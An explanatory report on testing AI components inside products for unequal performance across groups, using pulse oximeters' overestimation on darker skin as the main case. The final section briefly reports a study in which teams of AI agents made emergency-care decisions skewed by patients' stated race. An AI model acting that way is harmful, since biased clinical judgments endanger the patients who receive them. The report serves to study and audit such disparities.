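# Auditing AI components hidden inside larger products for unequal performance across groups

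## Components inside AI products, and the pulse oximeter as an example

A company that makes a product using artificial intelligence (AI) usually buys or builds several parts and connects them so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. A component is any part that turns inputs into an output that other parts use. The product, or system, is the whole thing a user or patient encounters, including the components, the rules that turn their outputs into decisions, and the people who act on the result. Users seldom see what happens in the middle of this chain, so they are unlikely to notice if a component there works less well for some groups of people than for others, and the company will notice only if it checks.

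In a phone app for a doctors' practice, a patient might describe symptoms aloud. A speech recognizer turns the recording into text, a language model summarizes the text, and another model scores the summary for urgency. A nurse then works through a list of patients ranked by score. The patient sees a confirmation screen, and perhaps nobody sees the transcript.

If the recognizer makes more mistakes with some accents than with others, that difference in performance between groups is a disparity. A disparity means little without a stated measure. The usual measure for speech recognizers is word error rate, which is the number of words the recognizer got wrong, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A careful listener types the correct transcript, which serves as the reference standard, the independent measurement or judgment that testers take as the truth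 when they count errors. Scoring the recognizer's own transcripts against that standard is a component-level test. A system-level test scores only the finished product's output or its consequences. For this app, testers might take the patients whom doctors judged urgent, measure what share the app placed near the top, and check whether that share differs by accent.

The two tests can give different results. "I can't breathe lying down", transcribed as "I can breathe lying down", has one wrong word in five but the opposite meaning. A recognizer that drops every "um" may have a higher word error rate and do no harm. Testers can connect the two with a substitution test, in which they run the app on the same recordings twice, once with the recognizer's transcript and once with the human one, and see which urgency scores change.

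In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested a hospital model that uses 97 variables, including vital signs and laboratory values, to predict whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has one of these outcomes above a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By race, the AUC ranged from 0.814 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients to 0.862 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients. A hospital would want to know about this difference, but these system-level results do not show whether any one of the 97 inputs caused it.

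### How a pulse oximeter computes its number

A pulse oximeter is a clip that hospitals put on a patient's finger to estimate blood oxygen. Doctors want to know SaO2, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen in arterial blood, which a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures from a blood sample. Drawing the sample requires a needle in an artery, which hurts, and the result describes a single moment. The clip gives a continuous and painless estimate, called SpO2.

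It works by shining light through the finger. Moon, Daino and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse Oximetry*, describe the usual arrangement: two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red at a wavelength of about 660 nanometers and one infrared at about 940, with a detector that measures how much of each gets through. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red, and hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. Every heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger, so the detected light has a small pulsing part (AC) on top of a large steady part (DC), which depends on skin, bone, veins and everything else that does not pulse. The device divides the one by the other for each color and then takes the ratio of the two results:

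R = (AC red / DC red) ÷ (AC infrared / DC infrared)

A high R means that the red light pulses strongly, which indicates that much of the arterial hemoglobin lacks oxygen. An R of 1 corresponds to a saturation of about 85%.

Physics alone does not supply that last conversion. The Beer–Lambert law relates the light a substance absorbs to its concentration and to the distance the light travels, but tissue scatters light, so nobody knows the distance. Manufacturers therefore fit a curve. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and draw arterial blood, and the manufacturer chooses constants that make the formula match the blood samples:

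SpO2 = a0 + a1R + a2R² + …

The simplest version is a straight line, SpO2 = C1 − C2R, which Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) use in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*.

This curve is a fitted model inside a device. Its training data came from the volunteers, and it has a few learned coefficients. It covers saturations from roughly 70% to 100%, and Moon and colleagues call it unreliable below that range. Manufacturers keep their curves private. The curve also fails in a way that is familiar from learned models. When movement or poor circulation spoils the signal, the algorithm falls back to an R of about 1 and the screen shows about 85%, whatever the patient's saturation. Some devices may also contain machine learning in the modern sense. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, asks manufacturers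 to describe any such routines that clean the signal.

### How melanin gets into the reading

In theory, skin color should make no difference. Melanin, the skin's pigment, does not pulse, so if it dims the red light by some factor, it dims AC red and DC red alike, and the factor cancels. The same holds for infrared, even if melanin dims the two colors by different amounts. Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*, using an electronic simulator that sent pulsing light into home and hospital oximeters through filters of synthetic melanin. The readings stayed the same. With the darkest filter, two hospital devices gave no reading, but none gave a falsely high one.

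Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a different bench test, reported in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a glass slide in the light path, either clear or coated with a nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs shorter wavelengths more than longer ones. With the polish in place, an ordinary LED oximeter read too high, and the error grew as the oxygen level fell, but a laser prototype did not show this error. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the prototype, so independent replication would be welcome. Still, the difference between the two bench tests makes sense, because the earlier simulator contained no blood, so its filters could dim the light but not change how strongly hemoglobin absorbed what was left. The FDA's draft, citing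 the international standard for oximeters, calls simulators of this type unsuitable for judging SpO2 accuracy.

The cancellation assumes a single wavelength, but an LED emits a band of them. Melanin absorbs more of the band's short end, so the light that reaches the blood has a slightly longer average wavelength than the light the diode emitted. The nail polish shifted the center of the red band by about 7 nanometers. Around 660 nanometers, oxygen-poor hemoglobin absorbs much less light as wavelength increases, so the shifted red light pulses less, R comes out too low, and SpO2 comes out too high. In the infrared, the absorption curves are nearly flat and the same shift has little effect. The error grows as saturation drops because more of the hemoglobin is then oxygen-poor.

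An animal experiment supports the part about red light. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) used two pigs of a breed with dark and pale patches of skin. They put matched sensors on neighboring patches (on one pig, also on one dark ear and one pale one), so that each pair measured the same animal's pulse and blood. They then lowered the animals' saturation from 100% to about 70%, drawing around ten arterial samples during the descent. As oxygen fell, R rose less steeply under dark skin. The red signal had lost sensitivity, while the infrared signal was largely unaffected. Six paired trials passed quality checks, all with sensors that measure reflected light, whereas a finger clip measures transmitted light. The researchers also kept LED brightness equal on both patches, so a weaker signal under dark skin may explain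 some of the difference, and they could not rule out differences in blood supply.

The LED's bandwidth may not be the only cause of the skin-tone bias. Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, simulated the optics and found that the right calibration curve depends on melanin when the source is an LED with a 50-nanometer bandwidth, the upper end of what oximeters use, but not when it is a laser. However, they also discuss an earlier simulation by another group that produced a skin-tone effect without modeling bandwidth, and they suspect that several effects combine.

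The mix of skin tones in the calibration sample affects which patients get inaccurate readings. According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the people in a typical sample have light skin, so the calibration curve fits light skin and the oximeter reads too high on dark skin. If most of the volunteers had dark skin, the oximeter would read too low on light skin.

### Measures of error

For each pair of readings the error is SpO2 minus SaO2. Bias is the average of these errors, and the word has only that statistical meaning here; unequal performance between groups is a disparity. The spread of the errors around their average is their standard deviation, and its square is the variance. Oximeter makers report a single number that mixes the two, the accuracy root mean square or Arms, which is the square root of the average squared error:

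Arms² = bias² + variance

An oximeter with no bias and a standard deviation of 3 points has the same Arms, 3, as one that reads 1.5 points too high on average with a standard deviation of 2.6. But the second will more often give falsely reassuring readings for people who are short of oxygen.

Decisions usually depend on whether a reading crosses a threshold, so errors at the threshold need to be measured separately. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of people with a condition whom the test fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of people without the condition whom the test flags. An oximeter that reads high for a group will miss more of the group's sick members and raise fewer false alarms about its healthy ones. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for darker skin in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse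 oximeters*.

The most important error is occult hypoxemia, in which the arterial sample shows low oxygen, usually an SaO2 below 88%, while the oximeter shows an acceptable value, usually 92% or more. Rates are hard to compare across studies because the denominators differ. Martin and colleagues measure how often it occurs among patients whose SaO2 is below 88%, while Benner and colleagues calculate how many patients with a given oximeter reading have an SaO2 below 88%. Using published averages for bias and standard deviation (1.16 and 4.48 points for Black patients, 0.44 and 3.80 for White patients), Benner and colleagues calculate that 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients with a reading of 94% have an SaO2 below 88%, so differences of less than a point in both bias and standard deviation double the risk. Their model makes the simplifying assumption that errors follow the same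 bell curve at every saturation, but oximeters tend to read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones.

### Where the number goes

Other tools usually use the SpO2 value too. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when it crosses a limit. Hospitals also use it in the National Early Warning Score, which helps them spot patients who are getting worse. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* explains that an SpO2 of 95% or less adds points to the total from the other vital signs. A single point can move a patient over a risk threshold. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six such scores and used a total of 5 as the trigger for moderate risk, which 31.8% of 362,926 hospital stays reached.

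Some clinical rules designed for SaO2 now accept SpO2 instead. Putcha and colleagues give the example of a severity score for blood clots in the lung. Researchers validated the score with arterial values, but common online calculators now accept oximeter values. Medicare, the US public insurer, accepts either measurement when deciding whether a patient qualifies for oxygen at home. The original validation of such rules did not account for the oximeter's errors.

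Trained prediction models also use pulse oximeter readings (SpO2) as inputs. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the recorded race of intensive care patients, using 844 Black and 844 White patients matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity. The AUC was 0.72 when the inputs included pulse oximetry and 0.60 when arterial saturation replaced it. The oximeter's readings therefore contain information about race that arterial saturation mostly does not, and a model trained on SpO2 can pick it up. The experiment does not establish that this makes any clinical predictor worse for patients.

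### Foundation models as components

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies build into their own products. The simplest way to do this is to call the model over an interface. The symptom app sends the transcript and some instructions to the supplier's servers and gets a summary back, and its maker never has a copy of the model. A maker can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the maker's own examples. This produces a new component, so tests of the original model are no longer enough to show how it behaves.

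Some products use the model's embeddings rather than its text. Embeddings are long lists of numbers that place similar inputs close together, and developers train a small classifier on them. The app's urgency scorer could work this way. If descriptions of the same chest pain in two dialects have embeddings that are far apart, the scorer may treat them differently, and no one can see that by reading the numbers. A foundation model can also serve as a filter, which decides whether a message goes through, or as a judge, which grades another model's output. A filter's mistakes are mainly messages that never arrive. If a judge performs unequally across groups, it distorts the results of any test that relies on it.

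The comparison with oximeters is strong on the commercial side. Oximetry technology is also often bought from another company. One of the hospital monitors that Narayana Swamy and colleagues tested is GE-branded but uses technology from Masimo, a specialist supplier. People downstream trust the output enough to use it in place of the quantity it estimates. The headline test result, which the FDA calls Arms, is calculated across all readings and participants, much as a benchmark score averages over all its questions, so a group that makes up a small part of the sample has little effect on either.

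The comparison with the oximeter is weaker for components whose output has no single correct answer. An oximeter has one numerical answer to match, so its errors have a size and a direction. Even so, laboratories can measure saturation as a share of all hemoglobin or only of the hemoglobin able to carry oxygen, and the two figures typically differ by less than about 3 points in healthy volunteers. A speech recognizer comes close to having one correct answer, since careful listeners mostly agree on what someone said. But two good doctors will summarize the same complaint differently, so testers of a summarizer have to rely on raters, who may disagree, or on what happens to the patient afterwards.

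An oximeter is also much the same component in every product that uses it. Under the FDA's draft, a manufacturer that does not change the optics, signal processing or SpO2 algorithm may not need a new clinical study. A foundation model's output, by contrast, depends on the instructions each product gives it, so a result from one product may not hold in another, even if both use the same model.

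## Why pulse oximeters passed their tests despite misreading darker skin

Pulse oximeters spread through hospitals in the 1980s, and doctors soon reported that they were less accurate on darker skin. *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, a commentary on oximeter use during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites one such report from 1987. In 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin published a study of patients on ventilators, whose oxygen supply doctors often adjust based on oximeter readings. The review *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure using non-invasive ventilation* gives their sample as 29 Black and 25 White patients. Errors of more than 4 percentage points were more common in the Black patients (27% against 11%).

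Jubran and Tobin wanted to know how high a doctor should keep SpO2 to be confident that a patient had enough oxygen. A target of 92% was enough for 91.7% of the White patients but for only half of the Black patients. A target of 95% protected the Black patients, but it gave some of them far more oxygen than they needed, which can damage the lungs. In *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, Tobin and Jubran (2022) recall blaming calibration data drawn largely from White volunteers and urging manufacturers to collect data from Black patients. Thirty-one years later, they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to adjust its algorithm. Outsiders could not adjust the algorithms because they are trade secrets.

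*Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus, 2005) compared three brands of oximeter with arterial blood in a laboratory. The 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin breathed air low in oxygen, and each person's saturation was held steady for two or three minutes at a time. At saturations of 60 to 70%, the oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 3.56 percentage points in the volunteers with dark skin and 0.37 in those with light skin. Random error was no larger on dark skin. The difference in bias shrank as saturation rose, and with one brand it was statistically significant only below 70%, which is lower than approval tests go. A follow-up with 36 volunteers, *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007), found that dark skin also increased the bias at saturations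 of 70 to 80%, more so with adhesive sensors than with clips. Readings from different instruments could differ by up to 10 points on the same dark-skinned volunteers.

So the problem was in the medical literature, with numbers attached, well before the FDA last revised its advice on how to test oximeters.

### What manufacturers had to show

In the United States, a medical oximeter reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This comparison doesn't reveal the problem if both devices read too high on dark skin. Manufacturers also had to submit accuracy data. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended testing at least 10 healthy volunteers and collecting at least 200 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 readings, with saturations from 70 to 100%. At least two volunteers or 15% of the group, whichever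 was more, should have dark skin. For an ordinary finger clip, Arms should be no more than 3 points. This guidance was not binding, and manufacturers were free to take another approach.

Two volunteers out of ten would supply about 40 of the 200 readings. Forty readings from two people are much less informative than forty readings from forty people, because any peculiarity of one person's finger affects all 20 of that person's readings. If the oximeter reads 2 points too high on both volunteers, nobody can tell whether the cause is their skin or chance. The FDA took the 15% from census figures on race, according to its 2024 briefing for outside advisers, *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation*. Matching the population's proportions can still leave far too few people to measure an error, and in its 2025 draft the agency asks for many more participants.

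The agency also did not define dark skin. Most manufacturers that reported skin color after 2013 sorted volunteers into two or three classes, such as light, medium and dark, without a standard color scale. The international standard for oximeters, which manufacturers generally cite in their US submissions, had no requirement on skin tone.

It is also unclear how many manufacturers followed the advice. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 767 public summaries of oximeter clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. They found at least one term in 4.1% of summaries from before the guidance and in 25% of those from 2016 to 2024, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. A summary can omit a test that the manufacturer carried out, so 25% may understate compliance. But a hospital choosing an oximeter would have had little other information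 to rely on.

The volunteers were also healthy and had good circulation in their fingers, unlike many hospital patients. To advertise that an oximeter was accurate on people with a weak pulse, manufacturers could test it on an electronic simulator instead of volunteers. An oximeter could therefore go on sale without being tested on anyone with both dark skin and poor circulation.

The FDA asked even less of a company that bought its oximeter from a supplier. If the supplier's device already had clearance for the same use, the company could skip accuracy studies and cite the supplier's clearance numbers. It only had to show on a test bench that the SpO2 value arrived in its own product uncorrupted. This was a sensible test of the connection, but it meant that one small study of volunteers could support the clearance of every monitor containing the component, and that any disparity the supplier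 had missed would pass into all of them without another check.

### How a pooled score hides a group's error

Even a manufacturer that recruited the recommended volunteers could miss a disparity, because the main result was a single Arms calculated from everyone's readings together. Suppose, for example, that group A provides 85% of the readings and group B provides 15%. Random error has a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups, but the oximeter has no bias in group A and reads 2 points too high on average in group B.

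| | Share of readings | Bias | Standard deviation | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Group B | 15% | +2 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Everyone | 100% | +0.3 | 2.12 | 2.14 |

Since Arms² is bias² plus variance, it is 0 + 4 = 4 in group A and 4 + 4 = 8 in group B. The pooled figure is the average of these, weighted by each group's share of the readings:

Pooled Arms² = 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 8 = 4.6

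Pooled Arms = √4.6 ≈ 2.14

The limit is 3, so the oximeter passes easily. Group B's bias could rise to almost 5.8 points before the pooled score reached 3, and group B's own Arms would then be about 6.1, twice the limit.

Reporting Arms separately for each group would catch an error that large but not the original one, because group B's 2.83 is also under 3. Yet a bias of 2 points matters a good deal to a patient near a threshold. If a patient's SaO2 is 88% and errors follow a bell curve, the screen will show 92% or more about 2% of the time in group A and 16% of the time in group B. Arms cannot reveal this danger because readings that are too high raise it just as much as readings that are equally too low.

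The limit is also loose for a single patient. According to an FDA discussion paper, an Arms of 3 generally means that about two-thirds of readings fall within 3 points of the blood value and 95% within 6. Real data show the same pattern as the invented example. In *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, Shi and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies and estimated a bias of +1.52 points in Black patients, with low certainty, while Arms in the same group was about 2 or less.

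### What hospital records showed

In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an analysis of routine hospital records. They matched arterial blood samples from adults receiving extra oxygen with oximeter readings taken within 10 minutes. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, SaO2 was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients (88 of 749) and 3.6% of those from White patients (99 of 2,778). In a second set of records, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

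That second set dated from 2014 and 2015, so hospitals had held the evidence for years, but no one had compared the two measurements and counted how often a normal-looking reading was wrong for each group. The FDA could not have made this count from the reports of device problems it received, because few recorded the patient's race.

Several of the same researchers then studied general wards, rather than intensive care, in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022) analyzed 30,039 pairs of readings from 2013 to 2019. When the oximeter read 92% or more, SaO2 was below 88% in 19.6% of readings from Black patients and 15.6% of those from White patients. The difference was still 4 percentage points after adjusting for age, sex, illnesses and diagnoses. The relative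 difference is much smaller than in Michigan, and both rates are high, perhaps partly because the records did not show whether the laboratory had measured SaO2 with a co-oximeter.

Oximeters were far less accurate on these wards than in approval tests. Bias was 4.0 points in Black patients and 2.3 in White patients, with standard deviations of 7.3 and 6.6, giving an Arms of about 8.3 and 7.0. Some of this error comes from comparing readings taken minutes apart, but an Arms limit of 3 in healthy volunteers is a poor guide to accuracy on a ward.

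The disparity also appears in children. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2022) examined 9,023 pairs of readings and found occult hypoxemia in 9.6% of those from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children.

*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these analyses, used the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital visits in five databases. Patients had a 5% risk of an SaO2 below 88% when the oximeter reading (SpO2) was 94% for White patients, 95% for Asian patients and 97% for Black and Hispanic patients. This is not fully independent confirmation of the Michigan result, since one of the five databases also supplied Sjoding's 178 hospitals.

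### EXAKT, a study designed to measure the disparity

All of these studies relied on records that hospitals had kept for other purposes, and none measured anyone's skin. EXAKT ("exploring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones"), a British study that Martin and colleagues published in January 2026, measured participants' skin and tested five inexpensive fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to COVID-19 patients to use at home.

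The researchers recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. These patients already had a tube in an artery for routine blood samples, whereas testing the devices in people's homes would have required putting needles in the arteries of people who were mostly well. Just before each sample, staff put two of the study oximeters on fingers of the same hand and recorded the readings once they settled. The study collected 5,656 arterial measurements and 11,018 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings. Doctors did not use the study readings for treatment, and each patient wore a separate hospital oximeter throughout.

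For skin tone, the researchers held a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures reflected light, against the back of each patient's hand. From its readings of lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*) they calculated the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

A high angle means light skin, and a negative one usually means brown or dark skin. The researchers deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would include, and 150 of the 903 fell into the darkest category, below −30°. They compared a typical patient with dark skin (−44°) to a typical patient with light skin (46°).

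At the same SaO2, the five oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This difference had a large effect on missed cases. NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When patients' SaO2 was 92% or lower, the oximeters still read above 94%, and so gave no warning, in 7.6 to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin and 1.2 to 26.9% on light skin, depending on the device. For individual devices, the miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on dark skin as on light skin.

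Such a small shift can do this because most patients with low oxygen were only just below the threshold, so adding a point to the reading moves many of them above it. Of the 891 arterial measurements at or below 92%, 796 were between 88 and 92%.

The same shift reduced false alarms, and at high saturations, where all five oximeters read too low, the higher readings on dark skin were often closer to the truth. Martin and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to call oximeters worse on dark skin. This is fair about average error, but a missed case of low oxygen is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary call to a doctor. The shift also doesn't explain the whole difference between skin tones. The AUC for detecting low oxygen, which covers every possible threshold, tended to fall as skin got darker, so the readings were somewhat less effective at separating patients with low oxygen from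 those without it.

Arms showed no consistent pattern across skin tones because it consisted mostly of random error, and the differences in bias were too small to change it much. A regulator who saw only the Arms for each skin tone would have found no clear problem, even with the device that missed 62.2% of cases.

EXAKT provides little evidence on the most severe cases, since only 95 arterial measurements were below 88%. Its patients were also much sicker than the people for whom the NHS bought these oximeters, so the exact miss rates may not apply to home use.

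### Objections to the evidence

Most of the hospital studies used recorded race as a stand-in for skin tone. It is a poor one because skin color varies widely within every racial group, and race is associated with illnesses that might affect readings for other reasons. If the only problem were that some light-skinned patients were recorded as Black and some dark-skinned patients as White, the true effect of skin tone would probably be larger than these studies suggest. Confounding by illness is harder to rule out from records alone, so EXAKT's direct measurements of skin tone are important. Two earlier prospective studies of about 400 patients each had conflicting results. One found more bias on darker skin and the other found no effect, but both judged skin tone subjectively. Even EXAKT measured skin tone on the back of the hand, which may differ slightly in color from the fingertip, where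 the oximeter's light passes through.

Delays between paired readings can also add error, because oxygen levels change from minute to minute and a nurse who sees a low reading may turn up the oxygen before anyone draws blood. To create a racial disparity, though, the delays would have to affect Black and White patients differently. Valbuena and colleagues checked by narrowing the window. The adjusted difference in occult hypoxemia was 4.0 percentage points with pairs up to 10 minutes apart, 3.7 with pairs up to 5 minutes apart, and 4.6 with pairs up to 2 minutes apart. In EXAKT, staff drew the blood immediately after noting the readings, and the disparity was still there.

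Very sick patients often have poor circulation in the fingers, or low perfusion, which might explain part of what looks like an effect of skin tone. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues, 2023) examined the two together in the laboratory. When perfusion was low, oximeters showed 92 to 96% despite an SaO2 below 88% in 1.1% of cases with light skin, 8.2% with medium skin and 21.1% with dark skin. Low perfusion alone should have produced about the same figure in all three groups, so the two causes appear to compound each other. Approval tests left out this combination. The APSF, a foundation for safety in anesthesia, noted that laboratory studies had found a smaller bias than Sjoding's data suggested, and the combined effect may help explain the difference.

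Manufacturers reasonably object to pooling readings from many makers and models. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one company's devices, criticizes Sjoding and nearly everyone after him for drawing conclusions about pulse oximetry in general from such pooled data. Devices do differ a great deal. In EXAKT, the best device missed 7.6% of cases on dark skin, while the worst missed 26.9% on light skin, so the choice of oximeter can matter more than the patient's skin. But all five devices in EXAKT read higher on darker skin. They were cheap home models, and there is less evidence on individual hospital devices. Martin and colleagues cite one study of an FDA-cleared critical care oximeter that read considerably too high in patients with darker skin, but the study had only 12 patients.

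The last objection is that arterial blood comes only from patients whose doctors decided to draw it. Wong and colleagues found a sample for 5.6% of hospital visits by White patients, 3.4% by Asian patients, 2.8% by Black patients and 1.9% by Hispanic patients. This could distort the comparison in either direction. If doctors waited until Black patients were sicker before drawing blood, the sampled Black patients would have more low oxygen, both detected and occult, and the disparity would look too large. But a falsely high SpO2 is a reason not to draw blood, so patients with such readings would be missing from the data and the disparity would look too small.

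The records do not show which effect is larger, and extending results from them to everyone in a hospital is risky. Valbuena and colleagues did this when they estimated 573,000 additional instances of occult hypoxemia among Black veterans over the study period. Their estimate assumes that the oximeter was wrong as often in patients who had no blood test as in those who did. This problem affects EXAKT less, because its patients all had arterial lines and gave blood routinely. EXAKT also calculated miss rates only among measurements with low SaO2, so a disparity would not arise just because low oxygen was more common in one group.

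### Whether the missed cases harmed patients

Patients with occult hypoxemia have worse outcomes than patients whose SaO2 is adequate. Wong and colleagues, who defined occult hypoxemia as a pulse oximeter reading of 88% or more with an SaO2 below 88%, compared the two groups. Among Black patients, about 21% of those with occult hypoxemia died in hospital, compared with 15% of those with adequate SaO2. Among White patients, the figures were 26% and 15%. The two groups had similar levels of organ failure when the blood sample was taken, but a day later the patients with occult hypoxemia had more, averaging 7.2 on a standard severity score compared with 6.3. The association with death remained after adjustment for age, sex and that score, but the score was missing for more than half of the visits.

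These figures cannot show how much harm the oximeter did. The comparison group had enough oxygen, so the extra deaths may have come from low oxygen itself, or from whatever caused it, rather than from the false reading. The patients with occult hypoxemia already had higher blood lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, before the sample was taken. A better study would compare patients with equally low SaO2 to see whether those with falsely high readings received oxygen later and died more often.

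Other studies have similar limits. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*, a review, cites a study in which surgical patients with occult hypoxemia had about three times the odds of dying in hospital (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.3). A second review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, judges the evidence too sparse and inconsistent for firm conclusions about disparities in harm. Most of the studies it covers counted cases of occult hypoxemia in each group, then separately modeled the condition's association with outcomes. The review does find suggestive evidence that Black patients with undetected low oxygen received poorer treatment than White patients with the same problem.

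## How a component's disparity grows, shrinks or disappears inside a system

How much a falsely high oximeter reading affects a patient depends on how the rest of the system uses it. In an invented example, a hospital wants an alert to catch patients whose true arterial saturation has fallen to 90%, and sets it to fire when SpO2 is 92% or less. As in the pooled Arms example, the oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups, with no bias in group A and a bias of +2 points in group B.

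### What a threshold does to a small shift

For group A patients at 90%, the readings center on 90. The threshold is one standard deviation higher, so 16% of readings land above it and no alert fires. For group B patients at 90%, the readings center on 92, so half of them land above the threshold. A bias of 2 points has become a difference of 34 percentage points in the miss rate. The general formula is

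Miss rate = 1 − Φ((92 − SaO2 − bias) ÷ SD)

where SD is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its center.

| True SaO2 | Missed in group A | Missed in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 88% | 2% | 16% |
| 90% | 16% | 50% |
| 92% | 50% | 84% |

The difference is large only near the threshold. At a true saturation of 86%, the alert nearly always fires in both groups. The shift also reduces false alarms in group B. At 94%, the alert fires for 16% of group A and 2% of group B.

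A less precise oximeter would have a smaller disparity. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the miss rates at 90% would be 31% and 50%. The difference would fall from 34 points to 19, but only because group A's miss rate would rise. A tester who tracked only the difference would mistake this for an improvement.

Random error may also differ between groups, as it did on the veterans' wards that Valbuena and colleagues studied. If group B's standard deviation were 3, its miss rate at 88% would rise from 16% to 25%. Its miss rate at 90% would stay at 50% because the readings would still center on the threshold.

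Some products have no threshold at this stage and instead combine SpO2 with other inputs in a weighted score. An error in SpO2 then shifts the score in proportion to the weight on SpO2, which may be small. But somebody usually applies a cutoff to the score later to decide which patients to see first, and patients near that cutoff face the same problem.

### Second inputs and human checks

Suppose the hospital adds a second rule, which fires when a patient breathes too fast. It misses 30% of true cases in both groups, and its misses are independent of the oximeter's. Since either rule can trigger the alert, the system misses a patient only when both rules do, and the two miss rates multiply. The combined miss rate is 0.159 × 0.30, or 4.8%, in group A and 0.50 × 0.30, or 15%, in group B.

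| | Oximeter rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in group A | 16% | 4.8% |
| Missed in group B | 50% | 15% |
| Difference | 34 points | 10 points |
| Ratio | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| True cases needed per group to detect the difference | 29 | 133 |

Patients in both groups are much safer, and the difference between the groups has shrunk by 70%. But group B's patients are still about three times as likely as group A's to go undetected. Whether the second rule has reduced the disparity therefore depends on whether the tester measures it as a difference or a ratio.

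The disparity is also much harder to see. If group B makes up 15% of patients, the product's overall sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) is 93.7%, compared with 95.2% without the oximeter's bias. Few hospitals would investigate a shortfall of 1.5 points, and the overall figure, like the pooled Arms, does not show that the shortfall is entirely in one group.

Even a tester who compares the groups needs far more data. The usual formula for the number of true cases in each group is

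n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB))]² ÷ (pA − pB)²

where pA and pB are the miss rates and p̄ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the standards of proof: a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (counting errors in both directions), and an 80% chance of detecting a real one of this size. Testing the oximeter rule alone takes about 29 true cases per group, and testing the product takes about 133. These are patients who really have low oxygen, not patients in general. A random sample would need nearly 900 true cases to include 133 from group B.

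A product can instead raise an alert only when both rules agree, which reduces false alarms. The miss rates would then be 41% and 65%, a difference of 24 points. This is smaller than the oximeter's 34-point difference, but the product misses far more patients in both groups.

All of these figures assume that the oximeter and the second rule miss patients independently. The system's actual miss rate depends on how often the second rule misses patients whom the oximeter has already missed. If a nurse counts breaths only when the screen shows a worrying number, the count won't catch patients with falsely high readings, and the miss rates remain 16% and 50%. A human check can also have its own disparity. For example, blue lips are a traditional sign of low oxygen, but the color is harder to see on dark skin.

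Combining components that share a disparity does not cancel it out. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had teams of AI agents discuss emergency cases that differed only in the patient's stated race, and in all 20 set-ups the team's decisions leaned the same way as its members' first answers. Combining several kinds of input may not help either. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) cites a study of automated scoring of video interviews in which this did not reliably reduce disparities, even when it improved accuracy.

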